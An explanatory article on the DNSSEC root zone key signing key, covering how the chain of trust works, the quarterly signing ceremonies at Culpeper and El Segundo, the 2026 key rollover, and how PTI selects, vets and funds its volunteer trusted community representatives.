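# The DNSSEC root key ceremony and its trusted community representatives

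## What is the DNS root key, and why is it guarded this way?

The DNS root key is the cryptographic key at the top of the system that lets computers check whether the answers they get about Internet names are genuine. Its full name is the root zone key signing key, or KSK. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), keeps it in two guarded facilities in the United States, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Four times a year, staff and volunteers from around the world meet at one of the two for a key ceremony, a scripted, filmed procedure of several hours in which they use the key. The volunteers, known as trusted community representatives (TCRs), come from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, the American company that publishes the root zone, the list the key helps to protect.

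### Looking up a name

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers need. When someone types www.example.org into a browser, the computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for its users and usually belongs to their Internet provider or to a company such as Google or Cloudflare. If the resolver has nothing stored from earlier lookups, it starts at the root zone, the list of servers for .org, .com, .fr and every other top-level domain. The root's reply directs it to the servers for .org, which direct it to the servers for example.org, and those supply the address of www.example.org. The resolver sends the address to the computer and keeps a copy for a while so that it can answer later requests faster.

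The original DNS design gives a resolver no way to tell a true reply from a forged one. An attacker whose forged reply arrives before the real one can plant a wrong address in the resolver's memory, which sends everyone who relies on that resolver to the attacker's machine. This is called cache poisoning. Waterman (2007), in *Owning The Keys To The Internet*, described criminals using such tricks to make people think they were logging on to their bank. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that then supervised the root, warned in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008) that faster computers and networks had made the weaknesses easier to exploit.

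The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to the answers. A signature involves a pair of keys: a private key, which makes the signature and which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, with which anyone can check it. The operator of each signed zone signs its records, and the zone above publishes a fingerprint of that operator's key. A validating resolver, meaning one that checks signatures and rejects answers that fail, handles www.example.org like this:

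1. It starts from the public half of the root KSK, which it already has in storage.
2. It fetches the root's keyset, the short list of public keys in use at the root, and checks the KSK's signature on that list.
3. The list includes the root's zone signing key (ZSK). With this key the resolver checks the root's entry for .org, which contains a fingerprint of the key signing key for .org.
4. It fetches the keys for .org, confirms the match with the fingerprint, and uses them to check the entry for example.org, which contains another fingerprint.
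5. It fetches the keys for example.org, confirms the match again, and checks the signature on the address itself.

If any link fails, the user gets an error instead of an address. The signatures show where the data came from and that nobody altered it on the way, and they can also prove that a name does not exist. They do not encrypt anything or stop an attacker from flooding a server with traffic. The first edition of the rules for managing the key, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues, 2010), pointed out that the signatures also do not identify the person or company behind a name. A fraudulent shop can therefore have a correctly signed address.

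### Why there are two keys and two organisations

The root zone changes often, perhaps daily, and Verisign signs each new version with the ZSK. PTI uses the KSK only to sign the keyset, about every three months. Verisign generates each ZSK, keeps the private half and sends the public half to PTI. PTI signs the keyset containing the public half and returns the signatures, which Verisign publishes with the zone.

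Using two keys lets the more valuable one, the KSK, stay in a safe. If someone stole a ZSK, PTI could sign a replacement, and resolvers would pick it up without anyone changing a setting. Every validating resolver stores the public half of the KSK, so if someone stole the KSK, that public key would have to be replaced in all of them.

Two organisations hold the keys for separate reasons. In 2008 ICANN already vetted requests to change the root zone, and VeriSign (now Verisign) edited and distributed the zone file. Each sent the Commerce Department a plan for signing the zone that September, and NTIA classed both plans with models in which one organisation held both keys, ICANN in one case and VeriSign in the other. Engineers objected. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *NTIA NoI* compared an organisation that both edits and signs the zone to a fox watching the hen house, and preferred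 an outside signer who would act like a notary. Reid (2008), in *Response to NTIA NoI on DNSSEC-signing the DNS root*, also wanted separate holders, because one key would be used rarely and the other almost daily.

In the end, ICANN got the KSK and Verisign got the ZSK. The 2010 rules bar anyone from helping to control both keys. PTI now runs the KSK in place of ICANN, under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The notary comparison somewhat overstates the protection this provides. PTI certifies Verisign's key, not the zone that Verisign signs with it, so the KSK's guards never check the contents of the root zone.

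### The trust anchor and the box that holds the key

A resolver can check every key in the chain against the level above, except the KSK, which has nothing above it. The public half of the KSK, stored in the resolver as the starting point of every check, is the trust anchor. The RFC Editor's *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone* is blunt about this: "The reason for trusting a trust anchor is outside the DNSSEC protocol." In practice, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, resolvers get the anchor through ordinary software updates, or add a new one automatically after watching it appear in the root zone for a period under the current key's signature. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the name for the registry functions that PTI performs.)

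A recent key change showed what happens when an anchor is missing. On 11 October 2026, KSK-2024 replaced KSK-2017, only the second such change since 2010. ICANN reported four days later that the switch had gone as planned, and it intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. A few systems had only the old anchor. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* relayed an administrator's account of mail servers on older Ubuntu versions that could no longer find any signed domain, so undelivered e-mail piled up.

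Since the protocol gives no reason to trust the anchor, trust has to come from how people handle the private half of the key. ICANN stresses in its plain-language explainer that the key has value only while there is a guarantee that nobody has copied it. Copying a digital key leaves the original in place, so finding the key safe in its vault is little evidence that nobody has copied it. The guards also need a record of every occasion when anyone could have reached it.

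The key is kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs data with it without revealing it. If somebody opens, drops or shakes the device, it erases its contents. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), an outside engineer's account on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, mentions accelerometers and tamper switches as the usual triggers. Because this makes losing the key more likely, each site has two working HSMs and an encrypted backup of the key on a smartcard.

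### How several people can share a secret

Giving one person the power to unlock the HSM or the backup would undo much of the protection, so the designers used an m-of-n threshold, which requires at least *m* of *n* holders to act together. At each site, three of seven volunteers called crypto officers must supply smartcards to activate an HSM. Five of another seven volunteers, called recovery key share holders, must act together to unlock the backup.

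The two thresholds work differently. The HSM holds the whole KSK, and the crypto officers' cards only switch the device on. The recovery cards hold parts of the key that encrypts the backup. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which NTIA cited in its notice, describes a way to split a key that avoids two problems with cutting it into plain slices. With seven plain slices, every holder would know a seventh of the key, and losing one slice would make the rest useless.

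Take a two-of-three case. Let the secret be 12. Choose another number at random, say 5, and draw the line *y* = 12 + 5*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Now give each of three people one point on it:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 17) |
| B | (2, 22) |
| C | (3, 27) |

Two points determine a line. If A and C combine their shares, they see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. One step back from A's point, the height is 17 − 5 = 12, which is the secret. A and B, or B and C, get the same answer, so the group can lose any one share. B alone can't work out the secret, because lines of every slope pass through (2, 22). A slope of 4 would make the secret 14, and a slope of 7 would make it 8.

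B does learn a little here, because the secret must be even if the slope is a whole number. Real schemes avoid this by working with remainders after division by a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret. A five-of-seven threshold uses a curve whose equation goes up to *x*⁴ instead of a line. Five points determine the curve, while four are consistent with every possible secret.

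### How the root came to be signed

Sweden had signed its domain, .se, by 2007. But without a signed root, anyone who wanted to check signatures had to collect a separate trust anchor for each signed domain and keep it up to date. Reid considered the technology ready and called signing the root "largely a procedural and political matter".

The political question was who would hold the key. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, a consultant's report to the US Department of Homeland Security in August 2006 had listed key ownership and mistrust of American intentions as possible barriers. That October the department circulated a draft plan under which either a government agency or a contractor would operate the key. A German news site then reported that the department had demanded the "master key" to the Internet, and the story spread. Douglas Maughan, the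 official responsible, told Waterman that the draft proposed nobody in particular for the job, and he dismissed the idea that a holder would abuse the key as "just silly".

Critics wanted more than an official's assurance. In May 2007 the Internet Governance Project proposed dividing the signing among several non-governmental organisations, according to a Syracuse University announcement. Under VeriSign's 2008 plan, the organisations that run the root servers would share control of the KSK, and any five of them could use it. The Internet Governance Project thought five was too few, since ten of the thirteen operators it counted were subject to US law. It wanted a threshold above six at least, and preferably above ten. When a reader asked why six, its author conceded that a higher number makes it harder to assemble the holders, and that their independence matters more than the number. This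 applies to any threshold, because five holders who answer to the same government may offer no more protection than one.

One of the six models in NTIA's notice was a shared key, illustrated with a threshold of three out of five organisations. Reid preferred this model on political grounds because it could prevent any one organisation or jurisdiction from holding the key. In the system that went into service, one organisation instead holds the KSK at two sites in one country, and the threshold applies to individuals who hold cards and keys for that organisation's equipment.

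ICANN called for 21 trusted community representatives on 12 April 2010, excluding anyone affiliated with ICANN, VeriSign or the US Department of Commerce. ICANN (2010) said the purpose was to improve "confidence and acceptance" in DNSSEC among the wider Internet community, so building trust was part of the volunteers' role from the beginning. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) lists the people chosen, who came from 18 countries. Four were American, including Vinton Cerf, co-designer of the Internet's basic protocols.

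VeriSign and ICANN signed the root for internal use on 1 December 2009. From January 2010 the root servers began to carry a trial version with deliberately unusable keys, according to IANA's *Launch Status Updates*, so that engineers could see whether the larger signed replies caused trouble before anyone depended on them. On 16 June 2010 volunteers from more than ten countries gathered in Culpeper for the first ceremony. They watched ICANN staff generate the first root key, KSK-2010, and sign VeriSign's working keys for the following quarter, the objectives set out in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 1*. The signed root went into full service on 15 July.

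### What the key can and cannot do

Someone with a secret copy of the KSK could forge answers that pass every check. To fake www.example.org, the forger would sign a false root keyset containing their own ZSK, use that ZSK to sign a false entry for .org, and continue down the chain to a false address. They would still have to get these replies to the victim's resolver, by poisoning its cache or controlling the network path to it.

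Hoffman (2007), in *DNSSEC to be strangled at birth*, argued on a cryptography mailing list that people would notice a forgery, because a .net name signed by anyone but the operator of .net would stand out. This is persuasive if the forgery is shown to the whole world, but a forgery aimed at one resolver would be visible only to someone who examined the data reaching that resolver, and few people do.

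The key also protects less than its nickname suggests. An attacker can forge answers for unsigned names without any key, and by Verisign's count only about 4% of names directly under .com are signed. The encryption that protects web pages (HTTPS) relies on other keys.

No one can use the KSK to switch the Internet off, because it only makes signatures and doesn't carry traffic or run the root servers. If every copy were lost, existing signatures would remain valid until they expired. Validating resolvers would then start rejecting answers, and according to APNIC's account, their operators might have to turn validation off until a new key was in place. Users could lose access to domain names for a time and would lose protection against forgery for longer, but the network itself would keep running.

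ICANN rejects the claim, often made by journalists, that seven people control the Internet. The number comes from the community representatives, 21 volunteers who form three groups of seven. ICANN counts around fifty people with a direct part in the ceremonies, including these volunteers, and says that each ceremony needs at least a dozen people to open and activate everything. A crypto officer takes home a metal key to a deposit box, but the box is inside a safe, in a locked room that the officer cannot enter alone.

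## How does a signing ceremony work, and what does each person hold?

PTI held ceremony 58 at its El Segundo site on Wednesday 16 July 2025, starting at 1 p.m. The only task was to sign the keys that Verisign would use on the root zone from October to December. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58* (2025) schedules an hour and a quarter for check-in and lunch, four hours for the ceremony and half an hour for a debriefing. PTI kept the next day free in case the first attempt failed.

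Only two of the seven ceremonies that IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists from February 2025 to August 2026 had signing as their sole purpose. At the others, PTI also replaced volunteers, or brought in or destroyed HSMs. HSMs have a limited life because each contains a battery that staff can't replace on site, according to the IANA help page *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling*.

Ceremonies alternate between the two sites, according to Filip (2023) in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, a talk to Czech and Slovak network operators. A crypto officer serves only one site and so has about two ceremonies a year to attend.

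PTI's security coordinators write a script for each ceremony in advance, and IANA publishes the draft. The room has places for a few observers, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) advises them to read the draft before they come. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (version 3.5, 2022) sets out the steps that a script must contain. Some details may have changed since, as IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a version 3.7 from March 2024.

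### Rooms, safes and boxes

The rules behind the procedure are in the DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS), which Ljunggren and colleagues first wrote in 2010 and which reached its eighth edition in April 2025. They surround the key with barriers called tiers, numbered from the street inwards. Tiers 1 to 3 are the parts of the building between the outside and the ceremony room. The remaining four look like this:

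| Tier | Place | Who opens it | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ceremony room | An internal witness, with a ceremony administrator or system administrator | Their own door credentials |
| 5 | Safe room, a cage that people can enter only from the ceremony room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness | Their own door credentials |
| 6 | Equipment safe, containing the HSMs | One of two safe controllers for this safe | Its combination |
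| 6 | Credentials safe, containing the deposit boxes | One of two safe controllers for this safe | Its combination |
| 7 | Deposit boxes | The crypto officer who has the box, with the ceremony administrator | The officer's metal key and the administrator's guard key |
| 7 | HSM | Three of the site's seven crypto officers | Smartcards from their boxes |

Two staff members have set roles: the ceremony administrator runs the event, and the internal witness watches it and attests that everyone followed the procedure. A safe controller knows the combination to one safe and has no other access. Each site has four controllers, two per safe, and nobody may serve for both safes or at both sites.

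Tiers 5 to 7 together require one administrator, one witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. The DPS sets these seven people in four roles as the minimum, and nobody may hold two roles. It supports these numbers with an estimate of how unlikely it is that enough dishonest people would hold the roles needed for an attack.

IANA's procedure requires nine people for a signing. The two extra people are a second internal witness and a system administrator, who looks after the equipment and holds the codes for programming the door and alarm systems. PTI needs them because the ceremony room and the safe room must each always contain the combination of staff required to enter it. While the ceremony administrator and one witness are in the safe room, the other witness and the system administrator can stay in the ceremony room with the equipment and the guests.

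### What a crypto officer takes home

PTI gives each new crypto officer two copies of the metal key to take home, and the officer tries both in the lock. The deposit box opens only if the administrator also uses the guard key. Under the DPS, three crypto officers must be present before anyone opens a box.

In normal use, the smartcards never leave the site and stay in the box, in a uniquely numbered tamper-evident bag. Between ceremonies, each officer is responsible for keeping the metal key safe. The officers are volunteers, and under the procedure no contract obliges them to perform their duties. Someone who stole the key from an officer's house would still need the guard key, the combination of the safe and a way into the cage. The recovery key share holders keep their cards away from the site, typically in a bank.

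The cards need a PIN, but it adds little security. The DPS refers to a common PIN for the crypto officers, and a participant in the ICANN mailing-list thread *Thales Luna Credentials questions* said the practice at the time was to leave it at 11223344. Anyone who had an HSM and three of its cards could probably switch it on, so the protection comes from the locks around the cards. The participant was asking about newer Thales HSMs, which use tokens called iKeys instead of smartcards. The DPS uses the term "credentials" for both.

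If an officer loses the metal key, PTI can still force the box open at a witnessed ceremony and replace the lock. Routine work on the locks also takes place in front of witnesses. For example, two short administrative ceremonies accompanied ceremony 58, one for maintenance on the credentials safe and the other for programming locks. IANA published an annotated script and camera footage for both.

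### From the door to the signature

Staff escort the crypto officers and other guests into the ceremony room, while the building's systems log and film each entry. The administrator and an internal witness must escort the safe controllers into the cage, where each controller opens one safe.

At the credentials safe, the officers open their boxes together with the administrator and take out the bags holding their cards. Each officer can check the bag's number and seal to confirm that it is the same bag that went into the box last time and that nobody has opened it since. An HSM comes out of the equipment safe, also in a tamper-evident bag. The cards and the HSM must be in the ceremony room before any work with the key begins.

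The HSM connects to a signing computer with no network link. The administrator manually sets the computer's clock and the wall clock to within three minutes of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The computer runs an operating system called coen. IANA publishes coen with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so anyone can download the system and check it against the hash.

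Three crypto officers' cards then go into the HSM one at a time, each with the PIN, to activate it. At ceremony 58, the file name of the HSM session log is stamped 2:21 p.m., so preparing the room and equipment had evidently taken well over an hour.

The signing itself is short. The procedure requires the following steps once the HSM is active:

1. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a portable drive.
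2. The signing software checks the data in the request.
3. The participants confirm that the request is the one Verisign sent, usually by listening to a Verisign representative read out its hash.
4. The HSM signs the sets of keys in the request.
5. The administrator copies the signatures to a portable drive.
6. The administrator deactivates the HSM.

Participants spend almost all of a signing ceremony getting the key out under observation and putting it back. Ceremony 58 was scheduled for four hours, but its three signing runs started within twelve minutes of each other, at 3:15, 3:22 and 3:27 p.m., according to the time stamps in IANA's published logs.

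Deactivating the HSM also takes three cards, and under the DPS these should preferably be ones the participants haven't yet used that day. *A revised edition of the Root Zone KSK DNSSEC Practice Statement*, a notice from Davies, the ICANN official in charge of technical services, says a volunteer suggested this. When five officers attend, only three of their cards are needed to start the HSM, so including the other two when switching it off tests whether they still work, with no extra step.

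Before anyone may leave, the participants seal all the equipment and cards in tamper-evident bags, sign the bags, and return them to the safes. The signatures leave the room in a sealed bag while a witness watches. PTI then sends the signatures to Verisign and stores copies of the records off site.

### When something goes wrong

Ceremonies often depart from their scripts. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, on the blog of LACNIC, the Latin American and Caribbean address registry, a crypto officer wrote that ceremony 57 was their first in two years with "no exceptions to the script". That ceremony, held in Culpeper on 24 April, was also about as simple as a ceremony can be. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* (2025) lists only one objective, signing one quarter's keys.

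An exception is any unplanned event, such as a card that doesn't work, a safe that won't open or a program that crashes. The administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness. PTI documents the event and handles it as an incident. If the problem stops the ceremony and the administrator can't restart it in time, the matter goes to PTI's security coordinators, who refer it to the Policy Management Authority, a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives.

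Frequent exceptions are weak evidence of bad management, because even trivial faults count as exceptions. But they limit what the volunteer crypto officers can check, because the officers can't use the script to tell what should happen next while the administrator is improvising. The two people with a formal part in deciding how to proceed both work for the operator. The crypto officers can object or decline to provide their cards, but the procedure doesn't require their agreement.

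The administrator has some discretion, but PTI's key management policy requires the committee's approval and a written record for any deviation from it.

### What Verisign asks PTI to sign

Verisign changes its zone signing key every quarter, and CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) gives this as the reason ceremonies are also quarterly. Before each ceremony, Verisign sends PTI a key signing request, a file containing the public keys that should appear in the root's keyset over the coming quarter, grouped into the sets Verisign will publish. The HSM outputs a signed key response, which contains the same sets with the KSK's signatures.

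The danger at this stage is that someone at PTI could replace the request with a file containing their own public key. If the HSM signed it, every validating resolver would accept that key as a genuine root ZSK. A public key is a long number, so nobody can tell by looking at it who has the private half.

PTI and Verisign have several checks against requests that don't come from Verisign. Verisign sends its request over a connection on which both sides prove their identity, and staff carry it to the offline computer on removable media. Verisign also signs each set of keys in the request with its active zone signing key (ZSK), which proves that the sender has the private half of that key. The signing software verifies these signatures and looks for a link to the previous quarter's request, so a file from anyone else should fail.

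The remaining check is out of band, meaning it uses a different channel from the one that carried the file. Before the file goes into the signing computer, PTI computes the request's hash and compares it with Verisign's by telephone, fax or some other route. During the ceremony, a Verisign representative known to the participants can read the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker. The automatic link to the previous request can replace this reading, but PTI must still compare the hashes beforehand.

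An attacker at PTI could perhaps tamper with the file or the software, but getting a familiar person from Verisign to read out the wrong hash is much harder. The comparison does not protect against a fault at Verisign, because its representative would correctly read out the hash of a bad request.

After the ceremony the response goes back over the same connection, and Verisign checks the signatures against the public trust anchor.

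### A quarter in nine slots

PTI could sign one set of keys and let the signature run for the whole quarter. The DPS instead divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days, the last of which stretches to fill the remainder. Every slot has its own signed set, and each signature is valid for 21 days. For the quarter that PTI signed at ceremony 58, this produces the following dates, if each signature starts with its slot:

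| Slot | Starts | Signature expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 October 2025 | 22 October |
| 2 | 11 October | 1 November |
| 3 | 21 October | 11 November |
| 4 | 31 October | 21 November |
| 5 | 10 November | 1 December |
| 6 | 20 November | 11 December |
| 7 | 30 November | 21 December |
| 8 | 10 December | 31 December |
| 9 | 20 December | 10 January 2026 |

Because of the overlap, the old signature would normally remain valid for another eleven days if Verisign were late in changing to the next set.

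Short validity also limits the damage from a stolen ZSK. An attacker with the key could forge records in the root zone for as long as resolvers accepted a signed set that included it. If signatures were valid for a year, the forgeries could continue long after Verisign had changed the key. With 21-day signatures, they stop working much sooner, unless the attacker has also obtained the signed sets for later slots. The DPS therefore treats signatures for future use as confidential.

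The first and last slots of a quarter smooth the change from one ZSK to the next. In slot 1 the set contains the new key and the one from the previous quarter. In slots 2 to 8 it contains only the current key, and in slot 9 the next quarter's key joins it. Resolvers may store the set for up to 48 hours, so ten days is ample time for them to pick up a new key before Verisign signs anything with it. Because slot 9 includes the next quarter's key, Verisign has to work two quarters ahead. Its request for ceremony 58, in July 2025, had to include the key it would begin using in January 2026.

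PTI must hold the ceremony in the preceding quarter, at least 33 days before the new one begins. For a quarter starting on 1 October, the last permitted day is 29 August:

```
Jul      Aug      Sep      Oct      Nov      Dec      Jan
|--------|--------|--------|--------|--------|--------|---
    ^            ^         [1][2][3][4][5][6][7][8][9]
    |            |          slots of the quarter
    |            29 August: last permitted day
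    16 July: ceremony 58
```

PTI also cannot sign too far ahead. Outside an emergency, no signature may expire more than 180 days after PTI makes it. The last signature from ceremony 58 was due to expire 178 days after the ceremony, so PTI could have held it at most two days earlier. Together, the two rules give PTI about six and a half weeks in which to make the autumn quarter's signatures.

### Signing for more than one outcome

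Ceremony 58 needed three signing runs for one quarter because PTI was replacing KSK-2017 with KSK-2024. The root's keyset had included the new key since early 2025, while the old one continued to sign. If the new key had caused problems, Verisign would have needed a validly signed keyset without it, and the next ceremony could have been months away. LACNIC's crypto officer cites the possible withdrawal of the new key as a reason for preparing different scenarios.

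The names of the three logs fit this explanation. One run extended the existing phase, in which both keys appeared and KSK-2017 signed. Another allowed a return to the previous phase. The third would have extended that return if PTI had already withdrawn the new key.

The following summer's ceremony had more at stake because the quarter it covered included the change of signing key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four signing runs at El Segundo on 12 August 2026. One was for making the change as planned, one for reversing it, one for postponing it, and one for continuing without the new key. The runs began between 3:01 and 3:17 p.m. PTI also destroyed two old HSMs at the ceremony.

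The slots also explain the dates of the change, because a new KSK takes over in slot 2 of a quarter, after the first ten days. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, published before the change, expected the work to finish in October 2026. Slot 2 of that quarter began on 11 October, and the revocation of KSK-2017, planned for January, also falls in a slot 2. Under the DPS, PTI can postpone or reverse every phase until the revocation by having Verisign publish a different set.

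In August 2026, the crypto officers therefore used their cards to authorise several possible outcomes at once. Which one took effect depended on what Verisign published two months later, when the cards were back in their boxes.

### What the crypto officers can judge

A crypto officer in the room can see whether the bag is intact, whether the people present have the right roles, whether the administrator follows the script, and whether the hash that Verisign's representative reads out matches the one on the screen. These checks require little cryptographic expertise but several hours of attention.

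An officer can't watch the HSM make a signature and has to rely on the log and the screen, both of which depend on the signing software. The published operating system and its hash help officers check that software, and the DPS requires an outside review of the critical code that PTI writes for the signing system. Officers who haven't examined the code themselves have to trust other people's review of it.

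The officers have no say over the contents of the root zone. Verisign's request lists keys and dates but no domains, so they cannot use it to judge those contents. Most of the data the keys will sign doesn't exist yet. On 16 July 2025, for example, the root zone of 31 December had not been created.

If someone with authority over the root zone had ordered a change in November 2025 that many countries considered illegitimate, such as handing a country's domain to a new operator, Verisign could have signed the altered zone that day with a key that PTI had certified in July. No crypto officer would have needed to attend or provide a card. The officers could next have objected at a ceremony for a later quarter, but withholding their cards there would have put the signatures for the whole root at risk, including those for domains unrelated to the dispute.

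## How are the community representatives chosen and replaced?

PTI chooses the community representatives, who are volunteers from outside the organization who watch it use the root key. It writes the selection criteria, reads the applications, arranges the background checks and can decide when a long-serving volunteer has to leave. Before PTI took over the key, ICANN chose the representatives.

### The first volunteers

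In April 2010, ICANN planned to appoint 21 representatives provisionally and to judge whether the approach was viable after generating the first key that June. ICANN's chief operating officer, Brent (2010), told the heads of its advisory bodies in *Trusted Community Representatives* that ICANN would choose the representatives itself from statements of interest sent in by people in the Internet community.

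One of those people was Carlos Martinez Cagnazzo, a Uruguayan engineer who moderated mailing lists as a volunteer. In *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* (2025), he recalled that he applied mostly out of curiosity and did not fully understand what the role involved. He had to fill in a form and find three well-known people in the field to vouch for him, which he found difficult. Raúl Echeberría, then head of the regional address registry LACNIC, agreed to be one of them. Martinez Cagnazzo later became LACNIC's chief technology officer.

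These references make it hard for an impostor to become a representative. They also favour people already known to established figures in a fairly small profession.

ICANN selected 35 people that year, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, so it presumably had 14 in reserve behind the 21.

### Applying today

Anyone can send PTI a statement of interest at any time, explaining how they meet the criteria. PTI keeps these statements on file and reviews them when a vacancy comes up. A successful candidate has provisional status during the background check, then signs an agreement and a declaration. PTI also maintains a pool of about ten backup representatives, who meet the same requirements as the active ones and must be ready to fill a vacancy immediately.

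The seven criteria, in shortened form, are:

1. integrity, objectivity and intelligence, with a reputation for sound judgment and an open mind;
2. an understanding of the DNS and of how DNSSEC operations could affect the Internet;
3. the broadest cultural and geographic diversity that the other criteria allow;
4. familiarity with domain and address registries, technical standards, policy-making, legal traditions and the different kinds of Internet user;
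5. willingness to serve without compensation;
6. spoken and written English;
7. no place in an organisation affiliated with the management of the root zone, meaning PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

IANA accepts people who are committed to learning about the work, and strong technical knowledge is not the main factor in choosing them. This suits the job, which is largely checking seals and following a script.

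The exclusions have narrowed since 2010, when ICANN also barred anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. The present criteria don't mention the department, so as written they allow its officials to apply. They also allow candidates whose employers deal regularly with PTI. The fourth criterion favours candidates who know the domain and address registries, which rely on records that PTI keeps, and many of the people who know those registries best work for them.

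### The background check

Representatives go through the same kind of screening as the staff who handle the key. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires a check of criminal history, professional references and financial records, repeated at least every five years. The DNSSEC Practice Statement (DPS) also requires confirming the candidate's previous employment and most relevant degree, and the check must go back at least three years.

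An outside company collects the information and sends it to ICANN's human resources department. The policy lists ten grounds on which PTI must consider rejecting a candidate or removing a serving representative. Some cover only the previous five years, such as a pattern of unpaid debts, or a conviction for tax fraud or for failing to cooperate with a police investigation. Others have no time limit, such as any conviction for violence or computer crime. Human resources staff must discuss an adverse finding with the person before reporting it to PTI's security coordinators and the lawyers.

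Some countries legally restrict access to criminal or credit records, so PTI may ask volunteers from those countries for professional references instead. Such a volunteer could therefore pass the screening largely on these references and the declaration that every representative signs.

In that declaration, representatives state that in the past fifteen years nobody has investigated them for fraud, theft or similar dishonesty, no court has found them responsible for it, and no government has disciplined them for it. They also state that they are not involved in any proceedings that could lead to such a result.

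The check and the declaration are aimed at people who might steal or take a bribe. Neither covers whether a candidate's employer has contracts with ICANN or whether the candidate owes anything to a government. ALAC (2014), ICANN's committee for individual Internet users, reported that some of its members wanted any representative serving indefinitely to constantly disclose potential conflicts of interest, to prevent "capture" by any one interest. The declaration doesn't require this.

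### Should the operator choose its own witnesses?

PTI has good practical reasons to make the choice itself. Its staff run the ceremonies and know what the work demands. They also have to apply the DPS's personnel rules to everyone in a trusted role, and they could hardly give candidates' credit histories to an outside electorate. PTI can also fill a seat quickly, because people in the backup pool have already passed the checks. Speed matters because a site needs three of its seven crypto officers to do anything with the key, so every empty seat reduces the margin. If several outside bodies had to agree on a name, the seat would probably stay empty for longer.

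IANA keeps the names of potential candidates and all discussion of them confidential unless both parties agree to disclosure. This protects unsuccessful applicants and likely makes referees more candid.

But confidentiality would also hide the bias that matters most here, which is if PTI passed over applicants who seemed likely to make trouble. Outsiders can't test for this because the published list contains only successful candidates, and they would need to see the unsuccessful ones too. The criteria would not help much either, because although anyone can find out whether a representative works for Verisign, PTI decides what counts as "sound judgment".

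PTI also expects its witnesses to promote the system. IANA asks them to use suitable opportunities to increase confidence in the management of the key. In *Call for Volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives*, a recruitment notice circulated by Batayneh (2017), ICANN called them "ambassadors" for the technical community. It is reasonable to ask witnesses to report back to the community, but a representative who came to think that people had too much confidence in the system would be at odds with part of the job description.

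Subramanian Moonesamy, a crypto officer from Mauritius who serves at El Segundo, raised the problem when ICANN consulted the public about the role. Moonesamy (2014), in *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, observed that people may expect officers to give an honest assessment, while ICANN "might take adverse action" against an officer whose assessment it did not like. Moonesamy also knew of no mechanism for assessing whether representatives did their job well.

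Twelve years later Moonesamy is still a crypto officer, and the longest-serving one. This is some evidence that representatives don't lose their seats for being critical, though the submission was fairly mild and Moonesamy thought the system worked.

The representatives' remaining independence comes mostly from their lives outside the ceremony room. PTI doesn't employ them and can't damage their careers much by dropping them. It publishes their names and countries, so other engineers know whom to ask about what happened. An officer who helped cover up a misuse of the key would risk their reputation among colleagues outside ICANN, as well as their volunteer post. Martinez Cagnazzo said his fellow representatives don't always agree with one another. PTI could select agreeable people, but it can't make them attend ceremonies once they have their metal keys.

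### Paying for the trip

For the first few years, representatives paid all their own costs. In 2010, Joe Abley of ICANN posted the call for volunteers to a mailing list for African network operators (Abley, 2010, *Trusted Community Representatives*). Stéphane Bortzmeyer quickly objected. He quoted the note that ICANN did not intend to pay for travel and predicted that this would be "a big issue" for most African operators.

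In its 2014 consultation paper, *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, ICANN said it did not pay representatives "in order to ensure their independence from ICANN". It also asked whether covering their expenses would reduce that independence.

Moonesamy thought the worry about paying for volunteers' travel was insincere. ICANN paid the firm that audited the ceremonies and still called it independent, so Moonesamy argued that an air ticket and a cheap hotel could hardly compromise a volunteer. Moonesamy had missed the February 2012 ceremony for lack of funds, and blamed travel costs for the difficulty of getting even four officers to El Segundo. ICANN was asking for the broadest geographic diversity while leaving people from distant countries with the highest travel bills.

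In *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning*, Olaf Kolkman, then a crypto officer at Culpeper, thought that anyone the community trusted to do the job should get funding, but only for expenses and only if an independent body allocated the money in a transparent and audited way. Some ALAC members saw no need for another source of travel funds, while others wanted an external fund with limits on who could contribute.

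Under the self-funding rule, volunteers who couldn't afford the trip needed an employer or sponsor to pay. This made them dependent on a funder ICANN had not vetted, rather than on ICANN.

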